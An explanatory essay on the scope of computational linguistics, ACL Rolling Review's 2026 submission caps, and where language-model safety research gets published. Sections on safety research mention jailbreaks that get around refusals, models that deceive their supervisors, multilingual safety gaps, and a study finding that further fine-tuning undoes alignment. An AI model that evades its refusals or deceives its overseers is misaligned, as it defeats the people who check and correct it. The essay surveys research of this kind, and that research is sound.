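Mortensen gave two examples of research that appeals to different people. Newari, a language of Nepal, has noun phrases whose meanings do not follow from their parts, and few machine-learning researchers care about them. Few linguists care about distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. The differences are clearer with two more cases, a paper on reasoning in language models and one on a coding agent, which is a program that uses a language model to write and run software. None of the three discussed all four cases,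 so the answers below are what each position implies.

| Paper | Bender | Goldberg | Mortensen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newari noun phrases | Yes | No, if it only answers a question about Newari | Yes |
| Distillation | Yes, if it serves a defined language task | Yes, if it is about processing language | Yes |
| Reasoning in language models | Not if the aim is a machine that thinks like a person | Yes | Probably |
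| Coding agent | Probably not | Unclear | Probably |

Bender's test depends on why someone did the research. Two teams could run the same experiment on reasoning, one to learn how people use language and the other to build a thinking machine, and she would welcome only the first. A reviewer who sees only the paper would find her test hard to apply. Goldberg's test is easier to apply, but it excludes the Newari paper from a society that has a track for linguistic theories. It also gives little guidance on the coding agent, which takes instructions in English but produces software.

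Mortensen excludes almost nothing. That is reasonable for a society with room for everyone, and it avoids losing good work to arguments about definitions. But by 2026 the ACL had far more papers than reviewers, and this approach does not help an editor in that position.

### Resnik's keynote and Bird's proposals

Philip Resnik, a linguist and computer scientist at the University of Maryland, returned to the question in a keynote at the San Diego meeting on 5 July 2026. In his summary, which Mark Liberman published in Language Log's *Phil Resnik's ACL keynote*, he called the field's situation a "success catastrophe". The commercial success of language models had upset three balances:

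- between using the knowledge of earlier generations and taking up new approaches
- between studying language as something distinctively human and treating it as a way to get information in and out of AI systems
- between adding to human knowledge and helping young researchers to get jobs, especially in industry

Resnik said the second had come to dominate in each case. The field had swung between approaches before, but he thought it had stopped doing so because power was concentrated in a few hands and everyone had converged on methods that need enormous resources. He said that if the ACL's members stopped studying language for its own sake, their meeting would become one more machine-learning conference. Unlike Goldberg, he counts NLP as the engineering branch of computational linguistics, so for him NLP cannot replace computational linguistics.

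Liberman preferred to compare the field to herds of grazing animals that move with the seasons. He and Kenneth Church had written in 2021 that several research communities exist at any time, and that the next dominant approach usually starts in one that looks marginal. The history of machine translation supports him, since few people in that area paid attention to neural networks in 2006, and they later became the dominant approach. But a marginal community needs jobs and fair reviewers to survive that long, and Resnik was worried about both.

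Resnik also said that papers by people showing they could use a language model to raise a score had brought peer review "to its knees". When the program chairs of ACL 2026 checked the final versions of accepted papers, they found more than 100 that cited nonexistent literature and rejected them. The meeting also included a symposium on linguistics and NLP, so the organizers had not abandoned the side of the field that Resnik defended.

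At the same meeting Bird (2026), in *Big AI is Accelerating the Metacrisis*, asked the ACL to act. Steven Bird, of Charles Darwin University in Australia, argues that large AI companies are worsening three connected crises: damage to the environment, the loss of shared meaning and the disappearance of languages. He also argues that much AI safety work helps these companies to avoid regulation. He makes seven proposals:

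1. Apply the ACL's ethics code, which puts the public good first, to members' conduct as well as their papers.
2. Protect the ACL from corporate influence, including sponsorship by companies such as Meta.
3. Restate the scope of the field in calls for papers, with human language at the centre, and encourage small models.
4. Give critical research on NLP its own track and reviewers.
5. Create a track for policy research.
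6. Issue public statements and policy positions.
7. Set out a vision of research that supports human life and the planet.

Bird's case against language models is one-sided. He calls their promised benefits "imaginary", which is hard to defend when leading models already do advanced mathematics. Some of his proposals do not depend on that case. A society can have conflicts of interest whether or not its sponsors' products are useful. One of the two ethics chairs of the 2026 meeting worked at Meta. His third proposal is close to a rule ACL Rolling Review now has.

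### Scope and submission caps

ACL Rolling Review expects every submission to contribute to "the computational processing of language". Using a language model does not by itself put a paper in scope. The editors apply this requirement particularly to work on machine learning, symbolic reasoning, code models and agents, and they may reject out-of-scope papers without review.

This is closest to Goldberg's position, but less strict. The Newari paper could go to the track for linguistic theories if it contributed something computational. The distillation and reasoning papers would have to show what they add to language processing. So would the coding agent paper, although ACL Rolling Review has topic areas called "LLM Agents for NLP" and "NLP and Code Models". Authors who apply machine learning outside language can still try to persuade reviewers that their work belongs. The editors suggest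 a rough test of a paper's connection to a field, which is to check how much of its reference list comes from that field.

The larger problem was the number of papers. ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) gives the figures for this year's two largest cycles, shown here with those for the cycle that served the Bangkok meeting:

| Review cycle | Submissions | Reviewers | Area chairs | Submissions per reviewer |
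|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 4,835 | 4,209 | 718 | 1.1 |
| January 2026 | 10,518 | 8,633 | 1,415 | 1.2 |
| May 2026 | 17,087 | 10,636 | 1,424 | 1.6 |

Until January, the number of reviewers had nearly kept up with submissions. Between January and May, submissions rose by 62% and reviewers by 23%, while the number of area chairs hardly changed. In response, the editors lowered the qualifications for reviewers and gave more work to authors with several papers. Machine-learning conferences are under similar pressure. ICLR (2026) received 19,525 submissions.

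In June the editors described a "luxury problem" of too many good-faith papers, and by September they also reported spam. In ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), the ACL's peer review committee said 38% of the May submissions came from authors with no available publication record. The committee limited the number of papers under review to what reviewers could handle, starting with the October 2026 cycle.

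Each submission must now name a qualified person who will review or chair and who vouches that the paper is ready for a leading conference. That person can support at most two submissions. Papers without such a person enter a lottery for the remaining review capacity, and the editors may reject those not selected without review. No author may submit more than 20 papers per cycle, or more than five as first author.

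The limits on individual authors will probably have less effect than the service requirement. Most people who submitted papers without providing a reviewer had submitted only one paper, so a cap of 20 does not affect them. The committee considered giving newcomers one free submission but decided the system could not support it. Instead, it widened the qualifications for reviewers and plans to match newcomers with mentors.

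This may affect the mix of subjects, even though none of it depends on a paper's subject. Reviewers qualify mainly through past publications in recognized venues, so an established group with a paper on a coding agent can usually supply its own reviewer. A linguist submitting a paper on Newari to the ACL for the first time may have to find someone outside the project to vouch for it, or enter the lottery.

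## Where safety research on language models is published

Safety researchers who cannot get a paper into the ACL's newly limited review cycles can submit it elsewhere. They study whether a language model does what its developers and users intend, especially when the model is very capable or someone is trying to misuse it. Their topics include training models to refuse dangerous requests, "jailbreaks" (prompts that get around the refusals), models that deceive the people supervising them, and ways to detect such behaviour.

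The ACL has a longer tradition of work on bias, toxicity and ethics, such as studies of the stereotypes that models learn from text. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the difference between safety and ethics research to how each group explains failures. Safety researchers usually blame a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers blame social and technical systems that reproduce old inequalities. By the paper's definitions, a method that makes a language model produce less harmful text is safety research, and an analysis of how hiring software perpetuates gender bias is ethics research.

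Some work fits both descriptions, such as a study of jailbreaks that make a chatbot produce racist abuse. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of co-authorship links were between people in the same field. But half of the authors with at least two papers had used vocabulary from both fields, so the divide may be less sharp than that figure suggests. Some safety research concerns the superhuman AI that Bender did not want the ACL to pursue.

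### Four outlets

| Outlet | Time until others can read the work | Review | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL venues | About six months without a preprint | Anonymous reviewers; reviews stay private | NLP researchers |
| Machine-learning venues | Similar | Anonymous reviewers; ICLR publishes the reviews | Machine-learning researchers, many of them at AI companies |
| arXiv | Days | Moderators, but no peer reviewers | Anyone |
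| Developers' own sites | Whenever the company chooses | Whatever the company arranges | Customers, journalists, regulators and rival companies |

EMNLP 2025 took submissions until 19 May, announced decisions on 20 August and met in early November. ACL Rolling Review does not accept papers that are under review elsewhere, so authors have to choose between an ACL venue and a machine-learning venue in each round. They can post the paper on arXiv either way.

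The machine-learning venues now include the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM), which began in 2024. ACL Rolling Review requires a safety paper to show that it contributes to the processing of language, but COLM does not. In a typical example from the *Accepted Papers* of SoLaR, a COLM workshop on socially responsible language modelling, researchers train a model to insert a special "red flag" token whenever it is producing harmful text or about to do so, because refusal training often makes a model less capable.

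Safety papers also win prizes at machine-learning venues. At ICML 2026, Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann won the award for an outstanding position paper, according to LMU Munich's *ICML 2026* (2026). Alignment methods keep models from producing harmful output, but Ball and Hackemann argued that governments and companies can use these methods for censorship and manipulation.

AI companies describe the safety tests they ran on a new model in "system cards", which they publish on their own sites. Company researchers can test models before release and examine training data that outsiders never see, but the company decides what to report. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) covers 24 leading models whose makers had published such reports. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but the makers of only five reported safety training and adversarial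 testing in several languages.

### The end of the anonymity period

Until 2024, the ACL barred authors from posting a preprint with their names on it from a month before a submission deadline until the decision. They could leave an earlier preprint online but could not update it. The ACL wanted to keep reviewers from learning who wrote a paper, since a famous name might influence them. Someone who finished a paper two weeks before a deadline had to keep it private for months or skip the deadline. The main machine-learning conferences also hid authors' names from reviewers, but they let authors post preprints at any time.

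The delay in publication was a particular problem for safety research because its results can go out of date quickly. A jailbreak, for example, may stop working as soon as the developer changes the model.

ACL dropped the restriction for papers submitted by 15 February 2024, the deadline for that year's Bangkok meeting. Authors still have to remove their names from the submission itself. ACL Rolling Review offers special awards and priority in borderline decisions to authors who promise not to post a named preprint until the meta-review is out. The editors can reject the paper if the authors break that promise.

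No one has measured how the change affected safety research. ACL venues published far more safety papers in 2024 than in 2023, but interest in the subject was already growing.

### Is there more safety research?

Saying that safety research has "shifted" could mean that researchers are producing more of it, that one kind of venue is publishing a larger share, or that the work is appearing somewhere else first. There is good evidence only for the growth in volume.

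Yong and colleagues searched the abstracts of papers from ACL conferences and workshops for the words "safe" and "safety". They read nearly 300 papers and discarded 28% as irrelevant. That left 7 papers from 2020, 11 from 2021, 13 from 2022, 34 from 2023 and 153 from 2024. Of those from 2024, 118 dealt only with English.

Their broad definition covers toxicity, bias, privacy and factual errors as well as alignment and jailbreaks, so the totals include much work of a kind the ACL has long published. The search also misses papers whose abstracts don't mention safety. It leaves out a 2020 paper on abusive language that didn't use the word, but may include a similar paper from 2024, when the term was more popular. Even so, new vocabulary is unlikely to explain all of a more than fourfold rise in one year.

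For arXiv, Movva, Balachandar and colleagues (2023), in *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research*, analysed 16,979 papers on language models posted between January 2018 and 7 September 2023. They found the papers by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model" and "ChatGPT", and used software to group them into 40 topics. Four of the topics bear on safety or ethics:

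| Topic | Share of language-model papers, 2018–2022 | Share, January–September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback and interaction | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Societal implications | 0.9% | 3.2% |
| Privacy and adversarial risks | 2.7% | 3.8% |
| Biases and harms | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Human feedback is central to alignment training, though the topic also includes ordinary research on how people use software. Its share of papers on language models quadrupled, while the share on biases and harms, an older subject, hardly changed. The total number of papers on language models was rising fast, so the number on biases and harms rose at about the same rate. By 2023 the two topics were about the same size.

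Newcomers to NLP wrote much of this research. Half of the first authors in 2023 had never co-authored an NLP paper on arXiv. Newcomers were more likely than experienced NLP authors to have a background in computer security and to publish in that category. Safety research could therefore grow quickly without ACL members changing subjects.

### Has it moved to other venues?

Roytburg and Miller provide the best comparison between venues. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. A language model then read the title and abstract of each match and rejected papers on other subjects. That left 6,442 papers. The results for the main venues, with safety and ethics combined, are:

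| Venue | All papers | Safety or ethics papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL venues | 52,604 | 2,156 | 4.1% |
| NeurIPS | 15,407 | 1,038 | 6.7% |
| ICLR | 10,599 | 602 | 5.7% |
| ICML | 7,979 | 406 | 5.1% |

The ACL venues published about as many papers on language model safety as the three machine-learning conferences combined, but these were a smaller share of their papers because they published many more overall. The figures combine several years, so they cannot show whether safety research moved from one group of venues to the other. A paper on gender bias also counts the same as one on deceptive models. The 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML are missing, which probably understates those venues' recent share.

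During filtering, the language model rejected 65% of the ACL papers that had matched a keyword, but only 2% of those from ICLR. This may be because ACL papers use words such as "testing" and "misinformation" more often in contexts unrelated to safety. Even so, the difference in rejection rates is so large that a gap of one or two percentage points between venues means little.

The evidence on where safety research appears first is weaker still. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, partly to avoid double counting, since papers are often posted on arXiv while conferences review them. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) included preprints in its review of 43 studies from June 2021 to June 2025. It found 22 conference papers, 13 preprints, 7 workshop papers and one journal article. ACL, EMNLP and the Findings series accounted for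 13 of the studies, and ICLR for three. But multilingual research is a traditional strength of the ACL, so these proportions probably do not hold for safety research in general. Some of the 13 preprints may also have appeared at a conference later.

Companies may have moved some of their work to their own sites. Movva and colleagues found that the combined share of language-model papers on arXiv from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta fell from 19.3% before 2023 to 13.0% in 2023. Companies may have published elsewhere, kept more results secret or done less basic research, and the arXiv figures don't show which. The figures also cover all research on language models, not just safety.

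Safety research has grown, including at ACL venues. No one has counted safety papers across all four outlets from 2023 to 2026, so there is no measure of whether the research has moved away from ACL venues.

### What the conferences call it

The ACL's venues have not consistently given safety research its own submission area. The call for the 2024 ACL meeting had an area called "Ethics, Bias, and Fairness" but none for safety. EMNLP listed "Safety and Alignment in LLMs" first among its areas for 2025 and kept ethics as a separate area. ACL Rolling Review's list of late 2026 again has the ethics area but none for safety.

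The editors revise the list of areas with the chairs of upcoming conferences. ACL Rolling Review records changes made in January 2026 with the EMNLP chairs and in August with the chairs of NAACL and COLING, another NLP conference. A count of safety papers by area would therefore show the subject appearing in 2025 and later disappearing, regardless of how much safety research was being done.

A paper's area also helps determine who reviews it. A jailbreaking paper might now go under ethics, language modelling or, if the target is an agent, "LLM Agents for NLP". Reviewers in these areas may look for different things.

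### From preprint to prize

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2025), a study of how easily alignment can be undone, won a Best Paper award at the ACL's 2025 meeting in Vienna. Developers usually align a model after pretraining by fine-tuning it on a comparatively small set of examples. Ji and colleagues found that when someone fine-tunes the model again, it tends to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining, a tendency they call elasticity.

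Their explanation treats a model as a compressed form of its training data. Pretraining uses far more data than alignment, so further fine-tuning disturbs alignment much more than it disturbs what the model learned in pretraining, possibly by orders of magnitude. In experiments with several kinds and sizes of model, performance fell quickly until the model had nearly returned to its pretrained behaviour, then more slowly. Elasticity was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining data. The finding is especially important for open-weight models, which anyone can fine-tune.

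The paper was public long before it won the award. Ji and colleagues posted a preprint on arXiv in June 2024 and presented a shorter version that December at SoLaR, a NeurIPS workshop. NeurIPS described one aim of the workshop as bringing together people who work on AI safety and those who work on fairness and ethics. The ACL published the full paper in July 2025.

The old anonymity rule would probably not have stopped them, since they posted the preprint well before the submission period for the Vienna meeting. Their case shows why it is hard to say where safety research is published. A count of preprints would list the paper under arXiv in 2024, and a count of conference papers would list it under the ACL in 2025. Machine-learning researchers could have seen it at NeurIPS between those dates.

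### Testing the models people use

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, a paper at the ACL's 2022 meeting, Samuel Bowman gave ACL members a safety reason to pay attention to the best models. He argued that researchers reacting against hype had begun to understate what language models could do, and that some cited failures of older, weaker systems as if they applied to current ones. Bowman thought this would make researchers less credible when they warned about existing harms, such as biased screening of job applicants, and leave people less prepared for more powerful systems. In the 2022 survey of NLP researchers, which he co-authored, 36% of respondents thought an AI-caused catastrophe plausible.

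His argument is a problem for anyone who wants NLP to rely on open models, because those models trail the best closed ones. A team that tests only open models and concludes that language models cannot yet do something dangerous may be wrong about the closed models already on sale. Researchers can avoid this mistake by limiting their claims to the models they tested, but their results then do not show whether the leading products are safe.

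Rogers accepts this point. Despite her rule on baselines, she considers independent analysis of commercial models necessary. One reason is that companies may test their products mainly in English. For *All Languages Matter* (2023), researchers compared the safety of four models' answers in up to ten languages. Yong and colleagues later added each model's lowest score to the results. Higher scores mean less harmful answers:

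| Model | Type | English | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Closed | 99.0 | 85.6 | 62.6 (Bengali) |
| PaLM-2 | Closed | 89.7 | 82.2 | 70.1 (Japanese) |
| Llama-2 | Open-weight | 85.4 | 77.5 | 63.5 (Hindi) |
| Vicuna | Open-weight | 94.0 | 69.3 | 18.4 (Bengali) |

ChatGPT had the best average and the best English score, but it did worse in Bengali than PaLM-2 did in any language. Tests in English alone would have made it look almost perfectly safe.

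The versioning problem applies here too, since nobody can now repeat the test on the 2023 version of ChatGPT. Movva and colleagues also warn that closed models make it harder to evaluate harms in detail.

A safety test can be useful even if it isn't repeatable in this way. It may be meant to show what a product was telling its users at a particular time, and that finding remains true when the product changes. Researchers can record the date, the model version and every answer, so that others can check how they judged the answers. Deciding whether to publish the prompts is harder, because other researchers need them to check the work, but working jailbreaks may also help people misuse the model.

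Repeating the test on an open-weight model would help explain why safety training fails in some languages, but it would not show how safe ChatGPT was for someone using it in Bengali.
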